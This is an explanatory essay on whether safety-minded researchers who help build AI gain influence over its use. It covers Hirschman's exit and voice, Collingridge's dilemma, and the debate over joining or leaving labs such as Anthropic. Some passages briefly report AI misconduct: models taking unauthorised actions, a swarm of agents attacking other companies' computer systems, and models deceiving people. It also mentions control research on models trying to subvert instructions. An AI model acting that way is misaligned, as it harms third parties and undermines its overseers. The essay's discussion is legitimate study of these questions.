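# Does building frontier technology give safety-minded researchers influence over its use?

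## What it means for builders to have influence over use

Researchers who consider a technology dangerous are sometimes asked to help build it. If they refuse, they give up any influence the job might have brought them. Many of those who accept expect builders to have some influence over how others use the technology. Physicists faced this choice over the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and biologists faced a version of it in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. It came up again for the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for cryptographers, and for the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. People working on artificial intelligence now disagree over the same choice. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic over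 the danger of AI, while Evan Hubinger, a colleague who agreed about the danger, defended the company's efforts.

An insider is someone who helps build a technology or works for the organization that builds it. A safety-minded researcher is someone who chooses or shapes their work in large part to prevent serious harm. "Use" includes whether anyone deploys the technology, who gets it, how soon, and with what safeguards, as well as what customers do with the finished product.

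### Access, effect and veto

The claim that a scientist "had influence" can mean several things. The weakest is access, which means that decision-makers hear the scientist out, whether or not they follow the advice. For example, an engineer at a company that makes small face-recognising drones may not want police forces to have them. The engineer has access if the chief executive listens with interest over lunch every month, even if the chief executive then signs the police contract anyway.

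An insider has an effect when something the insider says or does changes a decision. Suppose the engineer shows the chief executive, who is about to sign, that the drone confuses faces in poor light, and the chief executive therefore removes face recognition from the police version.

A veto is the power to stop a use or a project. The engineer has one by right if the company's rules require the engineer's signature on every sale, and in practice if nobody else can make the recognition software run on such a small machine.

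An insider need not acquire these forms of influence in a fixed order. Someone who leaks a memo to a newspaper may change a decision without meeting the person who makes it. A veto can work without being used, since managers who expect a refusal may never propose the sale. It can also be narrow, as when the engineer's refusal to sign stops only this company's drones.

Access is the easiest of them to document, because it leaves behind minutes, letters and invitations. Effect is much harder to establish, because when a decision matches a scientist's advice, the decision-maker may already have wanted that outcome, and may even have sought out a scientist who would recommend it.

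### Lasting influence

Influence over one decision may not carry over to the next. It lasts if it survives a change of leaders, new investors, or the arrival of rivals who never agreed to it. In the drone company, a new chief executive may not know or care what the last one promised. An investor may agree to fund the company only if it enters the police market. A competitor may sell the police a drone with face recognition, giving them what the engineer wanted to keep from them even if the first company keeps its promise.

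A limit is more likely to last if removing it would take a deliberate and expensive step. Civil aviation and nuclear power are examples. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, credits their safety records partly to the layers of redundant protection that engineers built into the equipment, operating procedures and training. It also helps that technically competent organisations run these systems, and that the risk is concentrated in a fairly small number of facilities or in highly standardised designs. A new manager at a power station inherits all of this and would have trouble undoing it quickly.

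Short-lived influence can still matter a great deal if the decision cannot be reversed. An adviser may need influence for only one day to stop a detonation or the publication of instructions for making a pathogen.

### The counterfactual

Judging what an insider achieved requires a comparison with the counterfactual, or what would have happened had the insider not taken part. Someone else might have taken the job and argued for the same restriction, in which case the insider added little. The project might also have moved more slowly. If so, the insider may have contributed to acceleration, which means making a capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have.

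Suppose a talented researcher joins a company and, as a result, a dangerous technology arrives in nine years instead of ten. Without new safeguards, it would then carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but the researcher persuades the company to adopt a rule that lowers the chance to 9 per cent. From inside the company, this looks like a clear success. But without the researcher, governments and outside scientists would have had another year to prepare. If they would have used that year to bring the chance down to 8 per cent, the researcher's decision to join has raised the risk by one percentage point. If they would have wasted it, the decision has lowered the risk by one point. The rule and the researcher's standing in the company are the same in both cases.

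Influence can also differ between one researcher and a group. A company may replace a single researcher within weeks, so that one person's refusal doesn't slow the work. If every researcher with the same safety concerns refused, the company might struggle to do the work, or it might do it with people who are less concerned.

Evidence that safety-minded builders influenced a technology's use is always indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Useful evidence includes how close other teams were to the same result, what decision-makers wrote before these builders spoke to them, and what happened in countries or companies that had no such builders. The comparison should also account for diffusion, which is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge of how to make it, to people its makers do not control. A builder may win a restriction at home while others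 learn from the same work how to make the technology without that restriction.

### The means that insiders have

Insiders have tried to steer technologies through a fairly short list of means:

- Ownership or a board seat carries votes. A board can dismiss a chief executive or block a deal, which amounts to a veto by right. Founders usually see their share of the votes shrink as new investors buy in, unless the company gives their shares extra voting power.
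- Scarce skill gives a veto in practice, for as long as the project cannot go on without particular people. It wears off as others learn the work.
- Expert advice, given in a memo, on a committee or before a legislature, secures access. The person who receives it normally remains free to ignore it.
- Technical standards are shared specifications that let products from different makers work together. The engineers who write a standard can put a protection into every product that follows it, but they usually cannot make anyone adopt it.
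- Patents and licences let an inventor forbid others to make or sell an invention, typically for up to twenty years from filing, or allow it only on conditions. In return the inventor has to disclose how the invention works.
- Public standing, such as a famous discovery or a Nobel Prize, makes journalists and politicians listen. It does not depend on the employer's goodwill.
- Resignation withdraws the researcher's skill. If the researcher explains the reasons in public, it also gives outsiders information they might not otherwise have had. It normally ends the researcher's access.

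Some forms of influence come from controlling a bottleneck, which is something that every user or maker of a technology needs and that few people control, such as a material, a patent, a standard or a source of funds. An insider may control one, but so may a government or an investor who has never built anything.

### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the choice between arguing from within and resigning in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member quits, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and object, which he called voice and which ranges from private grumbling to organised protest. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. People who object can give their reasons, but objecting takes effort and may bring retaliation.

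Managers have more reason to heed complaints from people who could leave. Yet Hirschman also argued that an easy exit can weaken voice, because people who can leave easily have little reason to take the trouble to argue. The first to go are often those who care most about quality and would have argued hardest. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The customers with the most pressing complaints moved their goods to the road, so the railway lost its most troublesome critics. Its managers could bear the lost revenue because public money covered the deficit. Economists expect competition to discipline a bad supplier, but here it reduced the pressure on managers to improve.

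Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation longer than calculation alone would, which gives them more time to change it through voice. Hirschman also noted that some exits are never complete. A parent who moves a child to a private school, for example, still lives among people taught in state schools. When an organisation's output reaches everyone, a dissatisfied member is choosing between voice from inside and voice from outside. A weapons scientist who is considering resigning faces this choice, because the weapon will still exist after they leave.

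Scholars still disagree about how exit and voice fit together. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* describes recent work concluding that power comes only from being able to exit easily, so the way to help weaker people is to give them more choices. Schoppa objects that this overlooks how limits on exit push people into collective action and voice. Both effects can apply to a researcher whom rival companies would readily hire. The researcher can credibly threaten to leave, but would also find leaving much less tiring than a long internal argument.

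### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing affects what any of these means can achieve. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, gave the standard account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people need to know what those effects will be and be able to change the technology, but Collingridge observed that they can seldom do both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to alter, but too little is known about its social consequences to justify altering it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Firms have built factories, users have changed their habits, and people whose income depends on the technology will fight to keep it as it is.

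Insiders are present early, when changing a design may take no more than an afternoon's argument. But they still can't foresee many of the product's effects, because these depend on what large numbers of people later do with it. Collingridge therefore looked for measures that do not require a correct forecast. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing how it becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. For example, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one that relies on a few very large, specialised plants.

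Collingridge also wanted to give more say over technology to people whom innovation usually leaves out, and less to established interests. A scientist who wins a restriction in a private meeting has influenced the technology, but has not necessarily given the public more control over it.

Later experience has been better than the starkest reading of the dilemma would suggest. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews the decades since and finds that the United States and other industrial democracies have controlled many such risks well, though often late. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The article adds that late control counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

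New technologies have been easier to control when they do harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, when precautions can be built into equipment and routines, and when the risk comes from the research itself rather than from products that people later deploy. They have been harder to control when the cause of harm is newly discovered, when the danger depends heavily on how people and governments respond to the technology, and when the technology is a broad capability that nobody can define well. Early recombinant DNA experiments, which took place in laboratories, look like one of the easier cases, while general-purpose AI looks like one of the harder ones.

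### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Starting a company gives a builder more of these means at once than joining one does, and people with safety concerns helped start three of the leading AI developers. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind, 2019). In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the highest risk for this century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that human-level AI could greatly benefit society or damage it "if built or used incorrectly". Since nobody could predict when human-level AI might come within reach, the founders wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for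 all ahead of its own interest. In the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the stated aim was to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei later explained that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe. A World Economic Forum podcast describes Amodei's focus as building systems that are powerful but also safe and controllable.

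## The case for building in order to steer

The people with safety concerns who helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build the technology they worried about. Anthropic's leaders have explained this choice at length, first in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and later in several essays by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Their reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

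1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people help to build it.
2. Some developer will lead.
3. The danger depends on how developers build AI, so a careful leader is better than a careless one.
4. Research on making AI safe needs the strongest models.
5. Rival companies and governments listen mainly to developers at the frontier, meaning those whose systems have the most advanced abilities of the time.

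Conclusion: people who fear the technology should build it carefully, at or near the frontier.

The conclusion could be false even if all five premises are true. A careful company that enters the race brings money, talent and competition into it, and the harm from these may outweigh the good its care does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed the two in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, when he was about to start work on the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as studying alarming behaviour in their own models, sharing the evidence and supporting good regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race and bringing dangerous systems closer. He thinks Anthropic is good for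 the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that a fair comparison must also consider what its staff would be doing instead.

Each premise is a claim about how the world works, so evidence could count against it. The third also contains a value judgement about which outcomes are better, and people may disagree about that.

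### A technology that is coming anyway

In 2023 Anthropic based its forecast on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Training one still cost far less than a project like the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to scale much further. This is evidence that powerful AI is feasible, but it would come regardless of what careful people do only if other developers were also able and willing to build it.

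In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) warns that deciding not to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Yet in a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he put China several years behind the United States in making advanced AI chips in quantity. If that is right, chips are a bottleneck, and the governments that control their export have some influence over when rivals can build powerful AI.

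A common objection is that every company can use the excuse that "someone else will build it." The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. On this view, Anthropic should stop, because that is what it would want every developer to do. Carlsmith replies that this reasoning works only if the other developers would choose similarly. Some say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's stopping would not lead them to stop. He still thinks the right solution is an enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers understand much better how to do it safely.

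If such an agreement held for several years, or if a leading company stopped and no rival took its place for a long time, that would be strong evidence that the technology was not coming anyway. Events in summer 2026 were a small, imperfect test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

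Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, has defended an approach he calls "plan C". As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, careful companies would accelerate as fast as they can and build very powerful AI well before anyone else. They would then use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. The plan would fail if the leading developers stayed within a few weeks of one another, because that would not leave enough time for the safety work.

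Amodei rejects this reading of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that the company is trying to set an example that others will follow, rather than to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He writes that setting an example works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who sounded closer to plan C. They felt locked in a race to get there first, he said, because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

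### Why it would matter who leads

Amodei thinks developers' choices change the odds of an AI disaster, though he recalls people talking about those odds as fixed, like a roll of cosmic dice. Whether someone can use a model to help make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer has added and tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

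But care helps only if careful companies can solve the problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that they can without arguing for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Anthropic looks able to manage safety if it mostly requires good operations and people who care about it, but that the outlook is grim whoever leads if the problem is much harder than that.

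In 2023, Anthropic allowed for both possibilities by describing three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and this is where a careful developer matters most. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm. The company acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. Decisive evidence that care is not enough might therefore come too late to act on.

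Past incidents provide some evidence about whether developers' care makes a difference. If careful and careless developers' models misbehaved equally often and equally badly, that would suggest it makes little. In the worst incident Amodei describes, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He concedes that similar incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, though he considers them less severe. A handful of incidents is too few to show whether the difference in severity came from care or luck.

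The premise also assumes that the careful company will stay careful. In his reading notes, *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak says the 2023 document doesn't discuss anyone's incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, so he thinks any claim that they will hold back needs a long justification. Carlsmith, who shares some of this concern, distrusts any account of Anthropic's good influence that requires the company to act at great cost to its commercial success.

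### Safety research on the strongest models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 why safety researchers need large models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI, for example, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Researchers also need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this is likely to come only from experiments on them. Paying to send questions to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers also need to look inside a model and change how it is trained.

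Amodei now uses a similar argument to explain why he opposed a pause in 2023 but supports slowing down today. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that using a pause to study those dangers would have been like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do show such behaviour, so he thinks that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, if a careful company sped up AI development by a year early on, the world lost less than it would by losing a year now. That is true for research on the models themselves, but governments could have used an earlier year to write laws and train inspectors, which does not require a strong model.

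Outside researchers could also do much of the work that requires the strongest models without building them, if developers gave them access voluntarily or because a law required it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts to whom it promises access similar to its employees'. If they can do safety research as good as the company's own, needing strong models is a weaker reason to found a company. Useful ideas have also come from outside the companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit, pioneered AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its instructions.

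In 2023 Anthropic described a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid research that sped up the release of dangerous technology, but it thought safety researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would learn too slowly. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

### The race to the top

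Amodei argues that one company can change the others through a "race to the top", which is meant to work in three ways. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract skilled people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. And detailed public analyses of the risks help outsiders oversee the industry. If all this works, the total risk from AI is lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

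His most concrete example is hiring. He writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This partly answers Matuschak's question about why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies here, so his claim is hard to check. The mechanism would presumably work best for practices that job applicants can see and that cost little to copy. It would be much better evidence if a rival adopted an expensive safeguard before any law required it, and kept it even when it delayed a product. If rivals copied only cheap practices, the race to the top would be too weak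 to achieve what Amodei wants.

Governments are the other intended audience. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei admits that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose more about their safety work. Amodei says many policymakers became more open to action only in the months before he wrote, when the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that made the danger to computer security obvious.

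This partly supports the premise, since the evidence came from a frontier model. But policymakers may have been responding to what the model could do, and might have responded the same way whoever had built it. People can also get attention by leaving. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon was neither an executive nor a famous scientist, but that the resignation post drew more than 115 million views and lawmakers called for regulation. Part of the post's force came from Coxon's three years at frontier companies, so it does not show that people without that experience would get the same hearing.

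Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a leading company can do more to raise other developers' standards but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. Whether careful developers have sped up AI progress is a separate dispute.

### From founding a company to taking a job

A founder has to compare the world with and without the company. The company will exist whether or not a researcher accepts its job offer, so the researcher only needs to compare the company with and without one additional careful person.

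The case for joining a company can therefore hold even when the case for founding it fails. Suppose that a company's existence raises the chance of a disaster from 10 to 11 per cent, and that the world would be better off without it. A researcher who joins and improves its safety tests might lower the chance by 0.02 percentage points, but also raise it by 0.01 points by making the company slightly faster and more respectable. Joining would still lower the risk by 0.01 points overall. Conversely, a company may be good for the world even though a particular researcher would do more good in government or at a non-profit.

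Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic is probably good for the world, but that this does not settle whether he should work there. He knows people working on AI safety inside institutions that he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. He accepts a presumption against joining a harmful organisation, because a new employee by default strengthens whatever it is already doing. Specific good work can outweigh this presumption, but whether it does needs checking case by case, with an allowance for bias. Even when it does, some people would think it wrong to take part.

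The argument gets weaker when many people use it, because a company cannot replace them all as easily as it can replace one. Each might be right that their own work does some good, even while together they sustain a company that does harm. Their work as a group would be justified only if the founder's case were also true.

Much also depends on the job. The case for joining is most plausible for work aimed directly at reducing the risk of catastrophe, such as:

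- research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend;
- tests for dangerous abilities;
- rules for when a company may release a model;
- security that prevents the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The employee's case for building in order to steer is least plausible for pretraining, the stage in which developers train large general models on huge amounts of data, because this work speeds up the technology most directly. Coxon did pretraining research, so someone could accept the case in general and still think Coxon was right to leave.

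Other work is harder to classify as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models easier to control, but it also makes them more useful and so easier to sell. Anthropic has defended it as safety research, partly because later safety methods built on it.

A company usually offers someone a job because it expects them to do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse, which some applicants overlook when they reason that someone else will do the job if they refuse.

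Having a particular piece of safety work to do is a stronger reason to join a company than hoping to change its culture or decisions. A better test for dangerous abilities is useful even if the chief executive never asks its inventor for advice, while someone who joins hoping for influence may gain only access. So for many safety-minded employees, the best argument for taking the job has little to do with influence over how the company uses its technology.

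### The people who stayed

Calls to leave intensified in autumn 2026. A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrote that he had once ignored warnings himself because he needed to believe his life's work was harmless.

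Two senior Anthropic researchers who stayed responded to Coxon largely by agreeing. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, but believed it was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was writing in a personal capacity, said the most senior employees were the most worried. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That fear is part of the case for having a careful company, while commercial pressure explains the behaviour without justifying it. Neither is a reason to think a worried researcher would do more good by staying than by leaving.

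Alexander, a commentator rather than an employee, has argued more directly against a mass departure. He gave the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") to the advice that worried staff should quit at once and take their concerns to the media and governments. He opposes it because he wants to keep plan C possible, and a careful company could hardly use its lead for safety work if its safety researchers had already left. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to have room to act well later.

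In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) also rejects the suspicion that the warnings are a sales tactic. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, though they could still be wrong that building AI will help.

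### What the holders concede

Carlsmith concedes several points that critics could use against him. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks that Anthropic itself could play an important part in such a disaster. He does not believe that any developer has an adequate plan. The best one he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems that are not yet superintelligent solve the problem in time. He thinks that medical and economic benefits do not justify the current risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He warns that people can use this argument as cover for wanting to be involved. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence.

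Carlsmith also expects the job to put pressure on his judgement. Colleagues may change his mind for bad reasons. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he was speaking for himself, but it must approve what he publishes about his work there. Shares in the company could make him reluctant to say things that would lower their value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why he would accept shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. As a precaution, Carlsmith arranges his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, though he accepts that some risk remains.

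Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. They may come to think alike, or hesitate to criticise the company. He accepts that he is adding to this problem. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, thinks the reluctance to criticise extends beyond the companies' staff. Funders and training programmes favour people who work with the frontier companies, so junior researchers learn to be cautious about criticising those companies.

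Some advocates of halting AI development think safety-minded people should press for a halt from outside AI companies, since the companies have strong reasons to resist one. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he does not want everyone to work on it, because somebody has to do the safety research that a pause would be meant to allow time for. He also thinks insiders can help bring restraint about, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger.

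So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would build it anyway has a duty to do everything possible to change that situation. Carlsmith accepts a version of this duty. He wants Anthropic to support efforts to ensure nobody builds superintelligence before it is safe, and thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race on its own. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that the company would drop out when it should, given the commercial pressure to continue.

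## The case that building speeds the race and buys little say

Carlsmith joined Anthropic while doubting that it would drop out of the race when it should. Other people with similar fears have concluded that they should not work for the frontier companies at all, or have left them. Three employees quit Anthropic within a few weeks of one another in August and September 2026 and explained why in public. Two outside critics, Yoshua Bengio and Nate Soares, added arguments in October and November. Together, their case has four premises and a conclusion:

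1. Competition sets the pace of development, whatever the people doing the work believe.
2. Safety work often makes the next model easier to release.
3. A careful company brings respectability and talent to the race.
4. People who build a technology come to believe whatever lets them go on building it.

On this view, researchers who fear the technology but build it anyway help speed up its development and get little say over its use, so they should leave or never join.

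The first three premises are about the effects of building, and the fourth is about how far to trust builders' own judgments of those effects.

### What the critics ask of people inside

None of the five critics argues for every part of this case, and they give different advice. Bengio is the only one who plainly tells safety-minded staff to leave, though he grants that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also doesn't ask them to stop building AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with no shareholders to answer to, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says it needs people like his readers.

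Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher whose resignation drew much attention, asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they could do without quitting. He objected mainly to a private company gambling on everyone's behalf. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

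Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the technical means of managing the pace of AI can be built, but that companies lack legal cover to restrain themselves together and governments lack the political will to make them. He doubts that governments will find that will while outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He therefore wants companies to report more about their progress and near-misses, and to let outsiders check their safety frameworks, the documents describing how they will handle dangerous abilities. He thinks that even holding progress at its present rate could be a win.

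Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) gives the company a great deal of credit for its safety research, its work on regulation and its warnings about risk, but finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify. Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic is now extraordinarily well placed to influence AI for the better, if it questions some of the beliefs that got it there.

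Soares, who posts as So8res and has long criticized attempts to build superintelligence, is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. He objects that Anthropic's leaders do not act as their own beliefs require.

### Competition and the pace of development

"Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety," Benton writes, because they would lose too much by falling behind. If he is right, a worried researcher could reach every executive and still change nothing, since executives who share the worry face the same pressure. Some do share it. Axios reports that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Yet OpenAI had begun training a much stronger model just days before he wrote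 this.

Zarkesh describes another pressure, which comes from good intentions. Employees who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. A precaution that loses the company its lead then looks bad for the world too, which makes compromises easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that risked falling behind. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more able) at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

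Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, said in Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he predicted that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

There is also evidence that beliefs do affect the pace. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier pretraining run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, and letting outside evaluators in. A company that cared only about keeping up would have done none of this. A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that staff and leaders can slow a company down, but only as far as it can slow without falling behind. That may not be far. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an outline of arguments for and against the strategy, CA23 (2026) expects the company to end up with less than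 a month's lead to use for safety.

The critics need the weaker version, in which each strong competitor adds to the pressure on the rest. If competition fixed the pace completely, another company could not speed up the race, let alone another researcher. Zarkesh says Anthropic added to the pressure by pushing the frontier itself and by giving OpenAI and Google more reason to concentrate on self-improving AI. Zarkesh also says it sped up China's progress through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. How much all this has sped up AI is an empirical question. But a single employee is responsible for only a small part of a company's effects.

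Bengio also rejects the claim that the right people must build powerful AI first, which American companies make about China and about each other. He rejects it because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. If so, it matters much less who builds it first. But this won't persuade a reader who thinks that careful developers could solve the problem with a few more months.

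### Safety work that helps a model ship

A company cannot easily sell a model that insults customers, ignores instructions or attacks other people's computers. Researchers who fix these faults make the model safer and also remove reasons to delay its release.

Whether safety researchers have sped up the race depends on what the company would have done without them. Suppose testers find that a new model can help someone make a pathogen, and the safety team builds a reliable filter in six weeks. If the company would otherwise have held the model back for six months, the filter brought its release forward by more than four months. If the company would have released the model anyway, the filter made it less dangerous and delayed its release by six weeks. Stronger competition makes the second case more likely, so critics who emphasize competitive pressure have a harder time arguing that safety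 work speeds up the race.

One sentence in Bengio's letter could be quoted to support the premise that safety work speeds up releases, but it is ambiguous. Bengio writes that safety efforts are not slowing the race enough because they sometimes clash with "their main goal of making the next model easier to ship". "Their" most naturally refers to the companies, in which case he means that companies sacrifice safety when it would delay a release, which is almost the opposite of the premise. The two claims could both be true of the same company, since one that puts releases first has reason to fund safety work that helps it ship and neglect work that would delay releases.

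Company executives have provided some indirect support for this case. Nolan reports that they have tried to claim that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. But when those models fail to do so, the consequences can be worse. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that researchers still have no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. This should worry someone considering a job in safety, because methods that make a model reliable enough to sell may fail on a much more capable one that those sales helped to pay for.

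Carlsmith's work on the document describing how Claude should behave is hard to classify, since a clearer document could well make Claude a better product. He acknowledges the argument that this work does little about the worst danger because that danger comes mostly from AI systems that disobey their instructions. He replies that a system could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, just as granting King Midas's wish led to disaster.

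The premise is much weaker for work that can delay a release, such as testing for dangerous abilities, and it does not apply to research that other developers can use to judge whether they should stop.

### Respectability and talent

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology business writer Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic benefits from believing in its own good intentions, because the belief gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement by critics who want to take away the company's reputation for safety. The statement, which appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, contrasts the company's warnings about self-improving AI with its race to build it first.

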